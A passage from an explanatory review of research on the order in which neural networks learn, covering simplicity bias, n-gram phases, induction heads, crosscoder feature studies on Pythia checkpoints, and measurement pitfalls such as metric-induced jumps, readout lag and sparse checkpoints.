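The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the patterns start out separate. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights still came close to its predictions. So did a nonlinear network trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each, although they warned that this match probably depends on the problem. Biderman and colleagues mention OpenFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible case in practice. It seems to learn spatial dimensions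 one after another, but they say it is unclear which theory of simplicity bias this fits.

### Averages first in image classifiers

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which properties of the data a classifier uses at each point in training. They began with a perceptron, a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. It first used the difference between the class averages, then also the covariances (how the inputs vary together within a class), and finally finer details.

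Covariances can change which feature a classifier should weight most. Suppose two classes differ by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another. A classifier that uses only the class averages gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. But if the first feature has a variance of 4 within each class and the second has a variance of 0.25, the first is much noisier. Dividing each difference by that feature's variance gives weights of 0.5 and 4, so the second feature counts eight times as much as the first. Someone who had examined the early classifier would have wrongly concluded that the first feature was the important one.

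The perceptron's boundary between the classes was a straight line throughout, so its use of the data became more complex but its function did not. The 2019 paper *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* reports that classifiers' functions start out essentially linear and grow more complex, but it leaves open how to measure the complexity.

Refinetti and colleagues then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and on three artificial substitutes. They tested every version on real photographs:

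| Training images | What they share with real photographs | Accuracy matched normal training for |
|---|---|---|
| Random images fitted to each class | Averages and covariances | About 50 steps |
| Images from a simple generator | Some finer structure as well | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a better generator | More of the finer structure | About 2,000 steps |

For the first 50 steps, the classifier learned nothing useful from real photographs that it couldn't have learned from their averages and covariances. This is indirect evidence about its mechanism, because two networks can have the same accuracy for different reasons. The researchers say measures finer than accuracy are needed.

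In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test. They trained classifiers on real images, then altered test photographs of one class as little as possible so that their averages and covariances matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of classifier assigned over 40% of the altered images to the new class, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the researchers changed only these statistics, the result shows that the early classifier depended on them.

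### From single words to longer phrases

Language models seem to move from short patterns to longer ones. An n-gram probability is the chance of a word given the n − 1 words before it, estimated from counts in a body of text. For n = 1, it is the word's frequency. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed five training runs and found that the models learned n-grams early and then gradually improved on the rarer ones.

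Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram probabilities. The predictions most closely matched single-word frequencies early in training, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. This happened in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in Mamba and RWKV models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads.

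This consistency makes the order easier to predict but less useful for identifying a mechanism. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the same text had a correlation of at least 0.93. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of the order. If networks with and without attention heads follow the same order, that order is little evidence of whether a network uses attention heads to make its predictions. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained for only 4,000 steps, so larger ones might develop differently.

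A correlation with n-gram probabilities also doesn't show that a model stores n-grams, because any good predictor would give "York" a high probability after "New" in many contexts, whatever mechanism it used.

### A plateau at the simpler solution

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task in which a simple solution and a better one make clearly different predictions. Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. The chain's probabilities are drawn at random for each sequence, so the network has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

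Suppose the only tokens are A and B, and the sequence so far is A B A B A B B A. It contains four of each, so a network that counts single tokens gives B a 50% probability of coming next. A network that counts pairs uses what has followed A so far, which is B three times and A zero times. The best estimate adds 1 to each count, which gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%.

Two-layer transformers without MLPs began by giving every token the same probability. They then predicted from single-token counts, and their loss stayed near that level for a long time before they switched rapidly to pair counts. By the end, the attention patterns in the two layers matched those of an induction circuit. One-layer transformers never switched to pair counts. When the next token depended on the previous two, the networks also went on to switch from pair counts to triple counts.

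To test whether the simple solution helped or hindered learning, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains where single-token counts carried no information. These networks learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on sequences from the original kind of chain. The researchers conclude that the simpler solution may delay the better one. Their caution is justified, because the new data may also be easier in another way. With two tokens, equal frequencies require A to change to B with the same probability as B changes to A, so each chain has one unknown probability instead of two.

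*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes that the study assumes unlimited data. A network trained on a limited set of chains might memorise them, and the order of learning could be different.

### Turning an order into odds

A known order of learning can supply the odds rule's prior odds, the odds before anyone has tested the network itself. Suppose someone trains ten networks on the Markov chain task with the same settings, and at step 500 eight of them predict from single-token counts and two from pairs. Adding 1 to each number, as before, gives odds of 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, that an eleventh network will be using single-token counts at that step.

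Now suppose the eleventh network is given the sequence above and assigns B a probability of 78%, close to the 80% expected from counting pairs. If this result is 30 times as probable for a network that counts pairs as for one that counts single tokens, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of pairs, so one easy test outweighs the evidence from learning order.

Learning order matters more when tests are hard to run or their results are ambiguous. If the test had favoured pairs by only 2 to 1, single-token counts would still have been more likely, by 1.5 to 1.

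The earlier runs also have to resemble the new one. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models usually went through the phases earlier in the Pythia family but later in another family. Edelman and colleagues built a simplified version of their transformer that could also represent the single-token solution but spent little or no time using it. Prior odds based on the transformers would have been wrong for the simplified model.

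### Early solutions that don't last

Learning order is a poor guide to the finished network if later learning replaces earlier learning. Belrose and colleagues' image classifiers became less sensitive to averages and covariances as training continued. By the end, they often did worse than guessing on the artificial test images.

They found a more complicated history in the Pythia language models, which they tested on random text that matched the training data only in how often single tokens or pairs of tokens occurred. Loss on this text reached a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again in the larger models. They think in-context learning caused the later fall, because by then loss was also lower on later tokens in a text than on earlier ones. If so, the larger models first used frequencies learned from the training data, and later worked out the frequencies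 from the text they were reading. Low loss on this text at step 200 would then come from a different mechanism than low loss at the end of training.

Older patterns can also remain alongside newer ones. Michaelov and colleagues found that their models gave common words too much probability, even after accounting for five-word statistics. Knowing that a model learned single-word frequencies first does not show how much it still relies on them.

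### How the training data can change the outcome

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For one of their statements, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Forming it requires what they call the hierarchical rule, which finds the main verb in the sentence's structure. A linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The two rules agree on every training question.

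Earlier work had found that transformers can switch from the linear rule to the hierarchical one if they train for long enough. Someone might infer that any network trained for long enough probably uses the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues' results show that this depends on the other training data, which consisted of statements for the network to copy. They trained 50 networks, each from a different random seed, on each mixture:

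- With no centre-embedded statements, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule.
- When every copied statement was centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.
- With a mixture, some networks settled on one rule or the other, and others kept switching between them.

All the networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions, so the researchers could tell them apart only by using sentences on which the rules disagree. They conclude that competition within the data causes the gradual shift from one rule to the other. Without competing sentences, the network learns one of the rules straight away.

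The content of the training data therefore gives better prior odds here than the usual learning order does. When the data had no centre-embedded statements, all 50 networks failed, which gives odds of 51 to 1 against the hierarchical rule after adding 1 to each count as before. These networks were small and had a vocabulary of 72 words, so the odds wouldn't carry over to a large language model.

The results also fit a suggestion by Biderman and colleagues that training may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones. Networks would then usually learn simple patterns first because those are usually the most common in natural data. A network could learn a complex pattern first if that pattern were common enough, just as Saxe and colleagues' network learns a strong pattern first.

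### Rivals of similar complexity

Learning order is weakest as evidence when the competing explanations are about equally simple. In the linear network, a pattern of strength 1 would have to start about 18 times as large, at 0.18 instead of 0.01, to get halfway as early as a pattern of strength 4. To match a pattern of strength 1.1, it would need to start only 1.4 times as large. Random starting weights could easily produce a difference of that size, so the order would vary from run to run.

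The Clock and Pizza algorithms are one such pair. A general tendency to learn simple things first gives no reason to think a network uses one rather than the other, unless one turns out to be simpler by a measure such as the local learning coefficient (LLC).

More detailed predictions about the path of learning could help where the general order doesn't. Edelman and colleagues analysed their simplified model mathematically and found that its first layer should develop a tendency to look back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. They then found the same pattern in their transformers, shortly before the switch to pair counts. This is better evidence than the order of the stages for their account of how the layers develop together, because we wouldn't expect the pattern from a simple preference for easier solutions.

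## Measurement problems and the move to large language models

Researchers have used the checkpoints that developers publish to follow circuits and learned concepts through hundreds of billions of tokens of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The results also show how much the apparent history of a circuit or concept can depend on the metric, the averaging and the choice of checkpoints.

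### Models with public checkpoints

Researchers who study mechanisms this way have mostly used three families of open models:

| Family | Developer | Models studied | Checkpoints used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model, from the random starting weights to about 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 1 billion and 7 billion | Up to 3 trillion tokens for the smaller model |
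| BLOOM | BigScience | 1 billion | 550 million to 341 billion tokens |

Pythia models are the easiest to compare across sizes because they were trained on the same data. Researchers left OLMo out of a 2024 comparison because some of its checkpoints were missing, but by 2026 other researchers could use 32 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B.

### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits for four simple tasks at every checkpoint of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each edge mattered and kept the smallest set of edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

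They studied indirect object identification most closely. To choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John", the finished models use three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in the larger models by heads that detect duplicate tokens, supply information about the repeated name.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

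The heads that did these jobs changed during training, while performance on the tasks stayed roughly level. In Pythia-160M, one name-mover head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), stopped doing so near the end of training, just as another head started.

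To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the heads said to perform each step by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced that step. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They didn't shift dramatically in any model once the circuit had formed.

Like restricted loss, these ratios come from an analysis of the finished network. Unlike restricted loss, they could easily have been low at earlier checkpoints, because a network that solved the task in another way would have depended on other heads. The steady ratios are therefore good evidence that the network kept using the same algorithm, although a ratio of 50% means something else may also contribute. The three-step algorithm correctly describes successive checkpoints, even though an explanation that names particular heads may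 be right about one and wrong about the next.

The researchers warn that harder tasks allow a wider range of algorithms and might show a different pattern. All their models also come from one family.

### Following features through pretraining

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers divide activations into features instead. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. To find features, researchers train a sparse dictionary, a list of thousands of directions, a few of which can be combined to approximate any activation.

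Dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints don't match up, so nobody can tell which feature in one corresponds to which in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints:

activation at checkpoint t ≈ f₁(x) d₁ᵗ + f₂(x) d₂ᵗ + … + a constant

Here f₁(x) is how strongly feature 1 responds to the text x, and d₁ᵗ is that feature's direction at checkpoint t. The value of f₁(x) is the same at every checkpoint. Training penalises long directions, so if the model doesn't have a feature at some checkpoint, that feature's direction ends up with a length near zero there. Plotting the length against the training step shows when the feature formed and whether it faded.

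Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features the models learned began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the loss fell quickly while the models learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features whose complexity another language model scored.

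They also examined which features helped Pythia-160M choose "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three features each made the largest contribution at different points in training, much as with the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues studied.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared a few checkpoints chosen around large changes. Pythia-1B's accuracy on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level to the end of training at 286 billion. The features behind it kept changing. For each one, the researchers estimated how much zeroing it would hurt agreement at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, then expressed the three effects as shares of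 their total:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model seems to have shifted from detecting particular fragments towards detecting grammatical categories, and some of this shift came after its accuracy had stopped improving. In BLOOM-1B, features shared across languages replaced separate features for different languages. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on their choice of checkpoints, that people used their judgement to label the features, and that their method of estimating effects doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

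Crosscoders also can't show a feature starting to respond to different text, because f₁(x) is the same at every checkpoint. A feature can grow, shrink or rotate, but if a direction in the network took on a new role, the crosscoder would have to represent this as one feature disappearing and another appearing. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders on networks that learn several tasks in turn, warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. Biderman and colleagues add that sparse dictionaries trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

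The date of a change can also depend on what researchers measure. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models, while Ge and colleagues found that induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens. These results needn't conflict, because Tigges and colleagues measured heads that copy any repeated sequence, while Ge and colleagues measured directions in a middle layer that respond to particular repeated text.

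### Jumps that the metric creates

A sudden improvement can come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Correct per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
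| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The first row rises in equal steps, but the second looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that metrics can produce apparent jumps like this. Kendiukhov describes the resulting dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and present in large ones. One side calls the abilities a mirage that disappears under continuous metrics, while others have found that some sharp jumps remain.

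The argument is mostly about finished models of different sizes, and a jump between sizes doesn't imply a jump during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares the two on a set of tasks and reports that models gained abilities gradually as they trained, even on tasks where performance seems to jump between model sizes.

The objection doesn't apply to the strongest cases in this literature. Olsson and colleagues' bump and the sudden drop in Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments are both in the loss, which is continuous. The objection does apply to BLiMP, the grammar benchmark Chen and colleagues used, because a model gets each sentence pair either right or wrong. If many pairs switch to right at about the same time, accuracy will jump even if the probabilities change smoothly. Researchers can check for this by plotting the average difference in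 log-probability between the sentences in each pair alongside accuracy.

### Outputs that lag behind the network

Continuous metrics don't help when the network contains information that its outputs don't yet reflect. In its last step, a language model applies the readout, a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's row and the final activation. It has to learn these rows during training too.

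A model's activations can distinguish singular from plural subjects before its predictions do. Suppose the final activation has two numbers. The first is always 0.1, and the second is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. Early in training, subtracting the output matrix's row for "is" from its row for "are" gives (−0.5, 0.02). The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is then −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03 for plurals and −0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07 for singulars, so the model always prefers "is". If the difference between the rows later becomes (−0.5, 0.9) while the activations stay the same, the score differences become 0.85 and −0.95, and the model gets both right.

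He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found something similar in Pythia-6.9B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the final activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was nearly perfect, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers, also stayed near chance. The activation therefore contained the subject's number, but a probe can't show that the model was using it.

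Applying a later readout to an earlier checkpoint's activations gave more mixed results. The final readout raised accuracy on Pythia-1B's step-1,000 activations from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% after the researchers rotated the final readout to align with the step-1,000 readout.

A further experiment used 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Slower readouts made the early gap between probe and output larger, and quadrupling the readout's learning rate made its features peak earlier. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The evidence is modest because each setting had only one run, but it comes from changing the suspected cause.

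In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Induction heads form in large models at close to the same point, 1% to 2% of the way through, so some of the changes that researchers date to this period may be changes in what the model can express. Some of the tests Tigges and colleagues used to classify heads also go through the readout, as He and colleagues note. The lag mostly disappears once the readout has reorganised, so this problem matters much less for heads that changed roles at 30 billion tokens.

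### Breakthroughs that the average hides

Conversely, a smooth curve does not rule out sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 100 equally common skills, one every 100 steps, and the loss on each falls from 1 to 0 in a single step. The average loss then drops by 0.01 every 100 steps, which looks like a straight line on an ordinary plot.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes in a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 148 + 275 = 423, getting the tens digit requires adding 4, 7 and the 1 carried from the units. Grouping the answer tokens by the shape of their loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best group, only 51% of tokens involved a carry.

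A token that needs two skills can improve for two reasons at different times, so the researchers also split each token's loss. If training moves the weights by Δθ, the part of the change in loss due to movement along a direction b is approximately

(b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · Δθ)

plus a correction for curvature. They chose 50 directions in which the loss curved sharply and grouped tokens by their curves along each one. The purest group now consisted of 97% carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

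The 97% is the best result from many groups across 50 directions, whereas the 51% came from a single grouping. Random directions, tested as a control, also produced a group with 90% carries. Splitting the loss therefore seems to matter more for finding the carries than which directions are used.

The evidence that the changes were sudden is weaker. The researchers located each breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerated most, and called it hidden if that point came after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off. About 36% of groups met this definition, compared with 3% for random directions and none for the undivided loss. But even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the definition identifies late changes whether or not they are abrupt. The researchers' plots do show some sharp drops.

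Kangaslahti and colleagues could do this because they measured the addition model every 20 steps. They expect that the more widely spaced measurements available for larger models would give less signal.

### Which change came first

Pythia's public checkpoints come from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then from every thousandth step. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be steps 1,190 to 2,380 of a Pythia run. Only the step 2,000 checkpoint falls in that window.

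Suppose a head forms d steps before an ability appears, and the checkpoints are s steps apart. If d is smaller than s and the head is equally likely to form at any point between checkpoints, the chance that a checkpoint falls between the two changes is d/s. With a lag of 200 steps and a spacing of 1,000, that is 20%. The other 80% of the time, the head and the ability first show up at the same checkpoint.

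One explanation might predict that the head forms 200 steps before the ability, and another that it forms 200 steps after. If both give an 80% probability to the head and the ability first appearing at the same checkpoint, that observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither explanation. Only a checkpoint between the two events would settle their order. More runs would help if their timing varied. With ten runs, the chance that at least one has a checkpoint in the gap is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

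If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and a head first appears at step 2,000 and an ability at step 3,000, the head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and the ability between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The head came first, but the gap between them could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens.

Even perfect records can leave it unclear whether a mechanism or an ability came first if both develop gradually. Suppose a head's copying score rises steadily from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 3,000, while accuracy on some task, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rises steadily between steps 1,400 and 2,400. With a threshold of 0.25 for both, the head forms at step 1,500 and the ability appears at step 1,650. With a threshold of 0.75, the ability appears at step 2,150 and the head forms at step 2,500. Researchers who claim an order should show that it holds across a range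 of thresholds.

Using denser checkpoints isn't always feasible. Ge and colleagues used only 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints because a crosscoder's memory and computation requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

### Structure in untrained networks

Some methods find sensible-looking structure in networks that have learned nothing. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders found features that responded to specific tokens at step 0, when the weights were still random. They credit Heap and colleagues (2025), among others, with establishing that such features exist. This can happen because even a random network gives each token its own starting vector, so a dictionary can pick out a direction that responds to the word "jump".

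People usually argue that a feature must be part of what the model learned because they can say what it detects. This argument is weaker when dictionaries trained on random weights also yield sensible features. If, hypothetically, dictionaries yielded sensible features 70% of the time on a trained model and 60% of the time on random weights, a sensible feature would be only 1.17 times as probable for the trained model. Researchers don't fully agree on how well the methods work on random weights. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse dictionaries did badly on fully random models.

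The starting weights can also distort a training history. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to the readout of Pythia-1B at 32 checkpoints, 24% of the dictionary's features seemed to peak early and then decay. When they refitted it using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share fell to 0.02%. From the first result alone, a reader might have concluded that the model learned many mechanisms early in training and later lost them.

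The same researchers used good controls when they tested whether the readout's rows had come to group words by meaning. They trained probes for 35 categories, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the typical probe scored at chance (49.9%) on the starting weights and 87.4% by the end of training. They also required it to beat a probe given only superficial facts about the tokens, such as their frequency and length. That simpler probe predicted some categories well early in training.

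Ge and colleagues found that most other features began forming around step 1,000. This is also safer evidence than a count of interpretable features, because it depends on change from the starting state. An ablation that damages performance on a task is better evidence still, because an untrained network cannot do the task.

### After pretraining

Companies rarely release a model straight from pretraining. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want. Tigges and colleagues didn't study either, and Ge and colleagues leave open whether features develop in similar ways during these stages.

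Other researchers have used crosscoders to compare models before and after this further training. For example, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with its base model. Such a comparison can show which features differ, but with only two checkpoints it can't show the order of the changes or detect a mechanism that formed and disappeared in between. Reinforcement learning also makes a training history harder to interpret because the model generates much of the text it learns from, so the training data change as the model changes.

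The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Tigges and colleagues found circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the feature studies stop at about 7 billion. Outside researchers can't repeat these analyses on the leading closed models, because the developers keep the weights and checkpoints private. The best reason to expect similar results in larger models is that models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm for indirect object identification, but that is a simple task that small models can do.

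Developers could run these analyses themselves if they saved enough checkpoints. In Pythia, many of the changes happen in the first 1% or 2% of training, where checkpoints saved every thousand steps are too far apart to show the order of the changes.
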